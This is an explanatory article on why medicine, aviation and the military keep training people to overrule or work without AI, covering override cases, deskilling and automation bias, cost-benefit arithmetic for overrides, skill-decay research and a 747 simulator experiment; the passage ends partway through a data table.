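# Keeping the human skill needed to overrule AI: training in medicine, aviation and the military

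## Why professions that use AI still train people to work without it

Doctors, pilots and military officers work with systems that do part of their job. An autopilot flies most of an airline flight, software marks suspected growths on a live video of the bowel, and chatbots summarise research for physicians and draft papers for staff officers. People remain responsible for the result, and employers and regulators expect them to overrule a system when it is wrong and to carry on when it stops working. Both require skills that people practise less once a system does the work. People in aviation have worried about this for decades, and the concern has grown more recently in medicine as AI came into daily use.

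Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts such a case from a few years ago, as told by Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* instead reports that the patient received a slow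 infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. The alert may have been right about the infection, but the treatment it led to was wrong for this patient.

### The steps of overruling a system

Hart's refusal involved four steps that also apply in a cockpit or a headquarters. A person notices that something does not fit, doubts the system, reaches an independent answer, and acts on it in time to make a difference. A person can fail at any one of these steps even if they are good at the others.

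To notice an AI's mistake, people have to look at the patient, the instruments or the ground as well as the screen. The catheter was in plain view at the bedside. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. UC Davis Health in California tried the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracked vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said nurses spotted trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Clinicians may also become less vigilant when a model is rarely wrong, and so miss the few errors it does make, according to AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare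 quality.

People who work with AI need to doubt it selectively. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team there are false alarms. A nurse who ignored every alert would miss the real ones. The useful skill is knowing which cases a system tends to get wrong and why, and an alert that comes without reasons gives a nurse little basis for judging it.

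To reach an independent answer, people need their profession's knowledge and practice in reasoning with it. Hart could say why fluids were dangerous for this woman, and the physician knew what to give her instead. A pilot needs to know which pitch and power settings will keep the aircraft flying, and a staff officer needs their own estimate of what the enemy can do. Lack of practice threatens this step most directly, because the system takes over the work of producing the answer.

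Acting in time requires manual skill in some jobs and authority in nearly all of them. Hart could refuse the fluids, but a physician had to order the alternative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a case in which Beebe followed a sepsis alert against her own judgment ("I can't know why. I just have to do it"), and the test came back negative. UC Davis replied that its protocols are recommendations and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. Beebe had evidently not felt free to override the alert.

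Overruling AI also creates extra work and legal risk for doctors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. A doctor who rejects the output has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and is liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool is right. Practitioners may therefore go along with a wrong output for reasons other than lost skill.

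### Deskilling, never-skilling, mis-skilling and automation bias

Most of the terms for what can go wrong come from medicine. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, links deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling to the habit of handing complex reasoning to AI.

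Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a practitioner once had. The usual example is a group of endoscopists. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that they found precancerous growths in a slightly smaller share of colonoscopies after a period of working with AI.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. In *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025), Bruce Levy, who directs a clinical informatics training programme at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, asks whether hospitals should make sure that young doctors can write patient notes before software writes the notes for them. The question matters beyond paperwork if writing notes is also how doctors learn to organise a case.

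Mis-skilling means learning an AI's errors as if they were correct practice. For example, a student might learn a chatbot's mistaken account of when to withhold a drug, and later treat patients by it with confidence. That student will be less able to catch the mistake when the chatbot repeats it than someone who never studied the subject.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system does not flag. It can affect people whose skills are intact. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 doctors, compared doctors given error-free recommendations from a language model with doctors given flawed ones. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. No doctors in the trial worked without AI, so the gap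 includes both the harm from flawed advice and the lost benefit of sound advice.

Deskilling and never-skilling both lower unaided performance (how well a person does the task with the system switched off), but they need different remedies. Someone who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, while someone who never learned it must start from the beginning, possibly under supervisors who assume the practitioner already has it.

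### How each profession trains and re-tests its people

An airline pilot first earns a licence by passing written exams and a flight test and flying a minimum number of hours. The pilot then needs a type rating, which covers one model or family of airliner and is taught mostly in a simulator. To keep working, pilots must also go through recurrent training and checks at their airline, commonly every six to twelve months, in which an examiner sets up emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. A pilot who fails cannot carry passengers again until they pass a later check.

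Doctors get most of their testing early in their careers. They gain medical knowledge and first meet patients in medical school, then practice during residency, the years of supervised work after graduation. Supervisors give residents more independence task by task, a process medical educators call entrustment. A resident first watches a procedure, then performs it with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor on call, and finally alone. After qualifying, American specialists keep their board certification by earning continuing-education credits and taking periodic knowledge tests, but usually no examiner watches them read a scan or perform a colonoscopy.

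Officers alternate between postings and schools. In the US Army, mid-career officers attend the Command and General Staff College, and a smaller number of senior officers go on to a war college. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* describes the Army War College's ten-month resident programme, in which students take an oral comprehensive examination after their core classes. The examination counts for less than 10 percent of the final grade, but most students report that preparing for it helps them connect the parts of the curriculum. Years may pass between schools, and although units hold exercises in the meantime, officers who plan operations have no licence to renew.

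These differences affect how soon anyone would notice that a skill had faded. A pilot's next check is at most about a year away, in a simulator where the examiner can switch off the automation. A specialist physician or a staff officer could go much longer without a comparable test.

### How many doctors, students and officers use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers "awareness or use". Most of the use was for clerical work or for working with medical literature. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% two years earlier. Among the subset of physicians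 who answered a question about loss of skills, 70% were somewhat or very concerned about current students and residents, but only 28% were concerned about themselves. Physicians with less than ten years in practice worried about their own skills more often (35%) than those with more than thirty (21%).

AI use is close to universal among the medical students researchers have surveyed. *How Medical Students Use Artificial Intelligence for Learning* (Cole, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 191 first-year students after a neuroscience module and found that 175 (91.6%) used AI, most often to prepare for examinations, review content, clarify concepts and generate practice questions. The cohort's examination results were similar to those of earlier years or modestly better. But 22.2% rarely or never verified the AI's output, which makes mis-skilling likely. *Self-reported artificial intelligence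 use, knowledge, and perceptions among undergraduate medical students* found that 92.45% of those surveyed at a Peruvian university had used AI.

The military numbers are large and less precise. In December 2025, the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that now include Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's statement in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them almost every day. At the start of 2025, before the portal existed, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports another official's higher figure. That weekly count exceeds the 1.7 million said to have ever used the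 portal, so one of the counts must be out of date or measure something else. Both counts mix officers with enlisted personnel, civilians and probably contractors, and the portal's stated purpose at launch included back-office work, so neither shows how often officers plan or decide with AI. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* reports that instructors at the college saw their students using AI, with varying expertise, during the 2026 academic year.

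### Cockpit automation and AI that answers in sentences

Most of the aviation evidence concerns conventional automation, while most of the medical evidence concerns AI. An autopilot holds a heading, altitude or speed the pilot has selected, or follows a route the pilot has entered, using rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. The display shows which mode is active. If the aircraft drifts from its altitude, the pilot can see this on an instrument within seconds.

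A large language model gives a conclusion and usually an argument for it. Abdulnour and colleagues write that such models differ from earlier tools because they simulate clinical reasoning with humanlike fluency, which makes them appear to have agency, and because they generate probabilistic responses whose reasoning the user can hardly inspect. A wrong diagnosis can read as well as a right one, and weeks may pass before anyone learns which it was. Much medical AI falls between the autopilot and the chatbot. The sepsis alert in Nevada and the software that marks growths during a colonoscopy learned from data, as language models do, but they show a flag or a box on the screen without an argument for it.

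Findings from aviation may therefore not apply to medicine. Automation mainly relieves pilots of handling the controls and tracking the flight path, and the rate at which those skills fade does not show how fast diagnostic reasoning fades. Student pilots also learn to fly by hand before they rely on an autopilot, so their main risk is losing skills they already have (deskilling). Medical students now have a chatbot from their first term, which makes it a more pressing worry that they will never develop the skills at all (never-skilling). The decline in vigilance that AHRQ describes is more likely to apply to both fields, because it depends much more on how rarely a system errs than on how the system works.

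### Two reasons for keeping the skill

One reason to keep people able to work without AI is that the system may be unavailable. An autopilot can disconnect when its sensors disagree, ransomware can shut down a hospital's network, and an enemy can jam the link to a distant data centre. Computing capacity can also run short. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that Harper covered that the department lacks the capacity to use AI in everything, though Stanley was talking about supply and cost, not combat. In an outage, people usually know at once that the system has gone, so they need no special skill to notice a fault or doubt the system. They also don't need to perform as well as the system, but they must be able to land the aircraft or treat the patient safely, however accurate AI becomes.

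The system may also be available but wrong, as it was for Hart's patient. A person then needs all four steps and must be right in a case where the machine is wrong. Regulators rely heavily on this ability. Toro-Tobon notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, and that this arrangement rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians short of time can both care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors.

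Calculators are a weak precedent for sceptics who doubt that AI will erode skills. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* recalls that people in the 1960s feared calculators would destroy pupils' mathematical skills. The fear proved unfounded because schools preserved the core competencies, including arithmetic, and moved the emphasis to higher-order reasoning. The precedent therefore gives little reason to stop teaching the underlying skills. The article also regards the likeness to AI as superficial, and with good reason. A working calculator does not get sums wrong, so pupils need arithmetic mainly for when they have no calculator or have pressed the wrong key. A doctor using a language model has to check whether its answer is true even when the model is working normally.

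Examiners need different tests for AI outages and AI errors. They can measure readiness for an outage by switching the system off and watching the person work. This reveals much less about whether the same person would catch an error with the system running, because the person doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. To test whether someone catches errors, the examiner has to leave the system on and let it give a wrong answer without warning.

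## When a person can usefully overrule a more accurate machine

An examiner can plant a wrong answer to learn whether a person catches it. This test doesn't show whether letting that person overrule the system improves results overall, because the same person will sometimes reject right answers. When a machine makes few mistakes, the person has many more chances to reject a right answer than to correct a wrong one. An older doubt is whether people can keep the skill at all while the machine does the work.

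### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how conventional automation, mainly in industrial process plants, undermines the people who stand by to take over from it. She first describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates everything possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

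Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. People mostly take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

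Diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, which people retrieve less easily the less they use it. This kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge gave an early warning of never-skilling, pointing out that the automated plants of the day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

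Monitoring a computer is harder than it looks. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. The computer also takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" if managers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough.

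The most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, yet they may need the greatest investment in training. But training is not enough for failures that unfold within seconds. For these, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, and said the plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, raised similar worries about airliners. Their diagram of cockpit automation puts high workload and fatigue at the manual end, and boredom, complacency and "erosion of competence" at the automated end. One airline's training manager described good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When these pilots went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they showed "inactivity or complacency", and the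 airline doubled their en-route training time. This evidence is anecdotal, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to lost flying proficiency.

They also suspected that moderately reliable equipment was the most dangerous kind. Crews expect an unreliable device to fail and become adept at handling it, while a very reliable one seldom needs them. A device in between seems highly reliable, then fails when crews are not ready. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) comes close to the opposite view, using an economic model in which workers build skill best with an AI that mostly works but occasionally fails. Both could be true, since occasional failures give people practice if they notice them but leave them unprepared if they don't. Wiener and Curry describe a failure that was hard to notice, in which a 707's autopilot disengaged so quietly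 at 36,000 feet that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Some of the engineers and pilots in that debate believed that a pilot who intervened in an automatic landing could add nothing but error. Simple arithmetic shows when they would be right. It needs four quantities:

- *e* is the AI's error rate.
- *d* is the chance that the person overrides a wrong output.
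- *c* is the chance that the person's replacement is right.
- *f* is the chance that the person overrides a right output, which is assumed to make it wrong.

Wiener and Curry recount three accidents, one for each of the human quantities. In Denver in 1976, a false stall warning sounded as a DC-9 was taking off. Its speed and pitch readings were normal, but the crew had only a moment to decide. They believed the warning, failing to override a wrong output (*d*), and ran off the end of the runway. Near Los Angeles in 1979, a safety device wrongly shut down a working right engine. The crew's response was also wrong (*c*): they shut down the left engine, which was working too, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. At Rochester, New York, in 1978, a captain rejected a correct output (*f*) by continuing an approach through three ground-proximity warnings. The aircraft crossed the runway threshold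 61 knots too fast and overran the far end.

Without overrides, accuracy is 1 − *e*. With them, a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) of cases stays right because the person leaves a right output alone, and a further share *e·d·c* becomes right because the person repairs a wrong one. Subtracting the original accuracy leaves the gain from allowing overrides:

**gain = e·d·c − (1 − e)·f**

Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases, and a skilled person overrides 60% of its wrong outputs, always with a correct replacement, and 2% of its right ones. The overrides then correct 3% of all cases and introduce errors in 1.9%, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96.1%. The table shows how this changes when the person's skill has faded or the AI is more accurate. All the numbers are illustrative, and *c* is 1 throughout.

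| | AI error rate (*e*) | Wrong outputs overridden (*d*) | Right outputs overridden (*f*) | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person | 5% | 60% | 2% | 95% | 96.1% |
| Faded skill | 5% | 40% | 3% | 95% | 94.15% |
| Skilled person, better AI | 1% | 60% | 2% | 99% | 97.62% |
| Faded skill, better AI | 1% | 40% | 3% | 99% | 96.43% |

A modest loss of skill can turn a small gain from overriding into a small loss, and so can a better AI, even if the person's skill doesn't change. Overriding breaks even when the AI's error rate, *e*, equals *f*/(*d·c* + *f*), which is about 3.2% for the skilled person and 7% for the one whose skill has faded. The break-even rate is higher when the person's replacement answers are sometimes wrong. In the first row, the gain disappears once *c* falls to about 63%.

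With an AI that errs 1% of the time, the skilled person would have to cut wrongful overrides from 2% to about 0.6% to break even. Training therefore has to make people better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones, because making them more suspicious raises both *d* and *f*. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn by checking an assistant, predicts that people who retain better judgment will override more of an assistant's wrong verdicts without overriding more of its right ones, at least where the verdict depends on rules they have practised. Experiments have measured how often people override in practice, and those rates matter more than the ones assumed here.

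### When one error costs far more than another

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer and an unnecessary second scan do very different amounts of harm. If *H* is the harm from leaving a wrong output in place and *h* is the harm from overriding a correct one, overriding reduces total harm when *e·d·c·H* exceeds (1 − *e*)·*f·h*. For the skilled person working with the better AI, this requires *H* to be more than 3.3 times *h*.

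When a rare error is catastrophic, overrides can easily reduce total harm even if they lower accuracy. Suppose the better AI handles 10,000 cases and makes 100 errors. Of these, 99 are ordinary errors that do one unit of harm each, and one is a catastrophe that does 1,000 units. If the skilled person catches 60% of both kinds, overrides prevent about 59 units of harm from ordinary errors and, on average, 600 from catastrophes. They also turn 198 correct outputs into ordinary errors, which adds 198 units. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.62%, but total harm falls from 1,099 units to about 638.

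That result holds only if people catch at least about 14% of the catastrophes and no more than about one in 430 wrongful overrides is itself catastrophic, as shutting down a working engine can be. If either condition fails, overriding does net harm again. Both rates are hard to measure because catastrophes are so rare, which also gives people little practice at catching them.

### Models of how skill fades as machines improve

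The table treats skill and AI accuracy as separate, but an organisation with a better AI has less reason to maintain its people's skill. Several formal models from 2026 cover this link. The most useful, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), models an organisation whose staff look for errors with help from an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. Staff skill shrinks by 15% each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation foresees this decline, bears all the harm from missed errors, and chooses the training that minimises its total expected cost.

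The model uses a standard index, *d′* ("d-prime", unrelated to *d* above), to measure how well people and software together tell errors from sound work. *d′* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each is converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared *d′* values add up. With a mid-quality checker, untrained ability contributes 0.25, trained skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25, for a total of 8.96. This gives a *d′* of about 3, enough to detect 91.1% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Without the checker, the total drops to 2.71, and the same staff detect 50% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

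Each extra piece of evidence helps less than the last, so a skilled person can add less when the checker is better, and the organisation trains people less. The next table compares three organisations after the checker has worked for a long time.

| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
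|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In this model, the organisation with the best checker lets skill go because that is the cheapest policy on average, not because anyone is careless or short-sighted. The parameters are illustrative, and the result holds only if skill and software substitute for each other, as they do in the model whenever the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. If a good tool makes expert interpretation more valuable, a better checker could strengthen the case for training. The model also covers only failures that people recognise. It leaves out automation bias, and because it fixes the false-alarm rate, it cannot show the harm from mistaken overrides. It is therefore more informative about outages than about catching a running system's mistakes.

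*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a worker whose skill grows towards their potential during unaided work and decays during work with AI. In the model, someone who uses AI for half the work therefore settles at half their potential. Even a fully informed decision-maker may accept this, because the productivity gains come before the loss of skill. When a manager makes the choice, it can conflict with the worker's interests. In one illustrative case, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI almost twice as much as a worker planning a ten-year career would choose.

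The choice may also be hard to reverse. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy more successful peers. In the model, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave people dependent on AI after the advantage has gone, because their own skills have eroded.

These models clarify how skill could fade but don't establish how fast. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits one pair of equations to skill loss in four fields, with forgetting rates that differ about 25-fold. It states that an estimate from a single point in time has no degrees of freedom, so the close fit doesn't test the equations.

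### The case for letting the skill go

A hospital or airline with a fixed budget could read all this as a reason to stop paying for the skill. As AI improves, wrongful overrides outnumber useful ones, and training has to keep getting better just for overrides to do as much good as harm. Gan and Gan's figures support this argument. Over a long run that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%, even though the first misses far more during the outages themselves (41.3% against 23.0%). Spending on a better machine can improve safety more than spending the same money on people.

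Studies of people working with AI have found similar results. Caosun and Aral cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI teams did worse on decision tasks than the better of the two alone, although they did better at creating content. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, cites a randomised trial in which a language model alone outperformed doctors, whether or not they had access to it.

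Automated checks can also catch errors without relying on human vigilance. Wiener and Curry credit the ground-proximity warning system, which became mandatory in the United States in 1974, with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain, even though it often gave false alarms. A pilot still had to respond to the warning, as the Rochester overrun showed, so the system is better evidence for adding automated checks than for removing people.

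People may also shift their skills to harder work instead of losing them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, expect doctors to shift in the same way towards complex reasoning and oversight of AI, and think deskilling becomes a legitimate worry only once a task is fully automated. But they regard never-skilling as the greater long-term threat. This is a large concession, because someone who never learned to reason through a case is poorly placed to oversee an AI that does. Germenis raises a different problem with preserving skills, which is that precision medicine is regrouping patients by molecular mechanism and predicted risk. A doctor could therefore keep a diagnostic skill and find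 that the disease categories it relies on no longer fit.

This argument is persuasive for routine decisions where errors are roughly equally harmful, the AI has a long record on similar cases and the work can wait during an outage. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can delay the decision, suspend the service or use a second source of evidence.

### Where the skill still earns its keep

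A second automated system is a weaker check on an AI when the same causes lead both into error. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and the second system misses a tenth of those errors, whatever their cause, 0.1% of cases end up wrong. But if half the AI's errors come from a source that misleads both systems, such as the same mistaken reference material, and the second system misses a tenth of the rest, 0.55% end up wrong. A person helps most by bringing evidence the machines lack, as the nurse Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. Mis-skilling, in which a person learns the AI's errors, would remove that person's independence.

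A crew in the air cannot suspend the service during an outage, and retraining after the failure comes too late. Gan and Gan give an example in which skill declines by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to work, so an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with 1.37 units. In their main illustration, guaranteeing that staff could detect at least half of errors in any outage adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. That extra cost may be worthwhile for an emergency department, while a clinic that can postpone its appointments may not need the guarantee.

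Unfamiliar cases matter because an AI's error rate in them can be far higher than its average. Suppose the AI's overall error rate is 1%, but 2% of cases are of an unusual kind in which it errs 20% of the time. If the skilled person from the table overrides only in those cases, overall accuracy rises from 99% to about 99.2%, whereas the same person overriding everywhere would lower it to 97.6%. So the skill can be useful even with a very accurate machine, provided that people recognise the unusual cases and remain good at them, which is difficult. Bainbridge pointed out that trainers cannot simulate unknown faults and should teach general strategies for them, and Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the kinds of cases they would face in an actual failure.

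Accountability is a weaker argument for keeping the skill than it seems, because making someone answerable for a decision does not make them able to judge it. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but as Gan and Gan note, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Liability matters more for its effect on the organisation's incentives. In the model, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps so little skill that its staff detect 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50% when the organisation bears all the harm.

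Somebody also has to find out how accurate the AI is. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that where there is no easy check, judging a piece of work takes about as much competence as doing it, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Nobody can estimate *e* in the override formula without a trustworthy way to decide which outputs were wrong.

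*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows why experts are needed and how easily a grader could misjudge an AI's answer. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from leading theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. Without hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two problems had left some conventions open, so the grading key accepts the alternatives that the AI agents used. Without that allowance, a grader could have marked a sound answer wrong. It took specialists to write the problems, and Chandra and colleagues still see a need for human experts to choose the right questions and turn them into calculations.

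Evaluating an AI takes far fewer people than using one, so this argument by itself justifies keeping a group of specialists, but not maintaining the unaided skill of every doctor or officer. Those specialists still need a way to learn, however. Many of the problems require adapting an existing calculation to a new setting. Chandra and colleagues note that supervisors often assign this exercise to new graduate students so that they master the techniques. Physicists have learned to judge answers to such problems by doing this work, which the AI now does for a few dollars.

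## Experiments on skills that go unpractised

Gan and Gan's model of verification staff assumes that skill shrinks by 15% each period without practice. Psychologists have been measuring the real rate for more than a century, at first by testing themselves. One learned to type, stopped, and tested himself after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. These early researchers found that their skills had faded but relearning took much less time than learning had.

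Most later experiments also test people who stop doing a task altogether. Airline pilots keep flying but hand parts of the job to automation, so researchers have tested them in separate simulator studies. All the pilot evidence below concerns conventional automation, not AI.

### How fast skills fade

Researchers usually express the loss of skill in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. Someone of average skill who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

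For many years the best-known estimates of skill decay came from a 1998 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports those results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, keeping only skills that involve physical movement. The table shows the average change in skill, measured in standard deviations, with the number of results behind each average in brackets.

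| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Skills involving movement, scored on accuracy (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

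The first figure for all skills leaves out three results for gaps of less than a day, which showed no loss. Tatel's text gives −1.40 instead of −1.27 for gaps of over a year.

Neither column falls steadily, probably because each row pools different tasks. The large early loss in the 1998 figures may come from artificial tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel excluded. The figures for long gaps, which matter most to professions, are based on very few results.

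The newest meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers skills with a physical component and draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. It treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into bands. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month. Speed fell by 0.06, as did scores that combine speed and accuracy. At these rates, people who don't use a skill lose half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined scores.

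These averages could overstate or understate the loss for a working professional. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform. Both findings suggest that a pilot or surgeon would lose less than the average. But many researchers average several attempts after the gap, and people relearn with each attempt, so the first may be worse than the published score. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, so the "retention" test may have acted as extra training.

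When a person has to overrule a machine, the first attempt matters a great deal. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of older research, describes commercial pilots whose proficiency had declined for years after certification. They regained it with 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air. That is little training for an airline to schedule, but a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected on approach has no time for it.

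### Control of the aircraft outlasts memory for procedures

"Procedural" has two meanings in this research. Tatel uses it for any learned action with a physical component. Aviation researchers use it for remembering which steps to take and in what order, as opposed to steering the aircraft. Procedural skills in the aviation sense fade faster.

Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The 2025 meta-analysis can't confirm this contrast, because it excludes tasks without a physical component. The flight experiments that Gawron reviews provide better evidence. In one from 1960, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees lost more of the procedures than of the control skills, and they lost more of the emergency procedures than of those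 used while manoeuvring. In a 1972 simulation of a spacecraft's flight to orbit, memory for procedures had deteriorated strongly after one month, while control declined only moderately over the first three.

Some of these losses have simple remedies. In a 1974 follow-up, people who rehearsed with static materials landed a simulated spacecraft after four months with no crashes and no significant loss of skill.

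Studies of pilots returning from long layoffs are small but broadly consistent with these results. Gawron describes a test in which 15 naval aviators landed on an aircraft carrier in a simulator. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than those away for one. In another study, private and commercial pilots scored lowest on manoeuvres they rarely practised, such as stalls and instrument flight.

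Flying just often enough to stay current may also not be enough to maintain a pilot's skills. A 1967 comparison of military pilots found more deficiencies among those who did only "proficiency flying" than among those with flying duties. Deficiencies were most common in tasks that required pilots to process information quickly while handling the controls.

### Boeing 747 pilots without their automation

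Pilots who use automation can stay in practice either by switching it off now and then or by following its work closely enough to do the same thinking themselves. An experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, published in 2014, tested whether either method was maintaining airline pilots' skills.

Sixteen active Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines volunteered. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours and spent about five hours at the simulator centre. The researchers chose Memphis as the destination because most of the pilots had never flown there. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

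The researchers first tested how well the pilots controlled the aircraft. The pilots used three methods to follow a route stored in the flight management computer: on autopilot, which they used only on the arrival; by hand, with automatic thrust and a flight director (a display that shows how to steer); and by hand from the basic instruments alone, which pilots call flying on raw data. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or far enough off course for the indicator to reach the end of its scale. The table shows the share of assigned courses, speeds and altitudes on which pilots made an error.

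| Phase of flight | Error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| | Speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| | Altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach | Sideways from runway line | | 0% | 6% |
| | Above or below glide path | | 0% | 13% |
| | Speed | | 0% | 6% |
| | Altitude | | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach | Course | | 6% | 13% |
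| | Speed | | 6% | 38% |
| | Altitude | | 0% | 6% |

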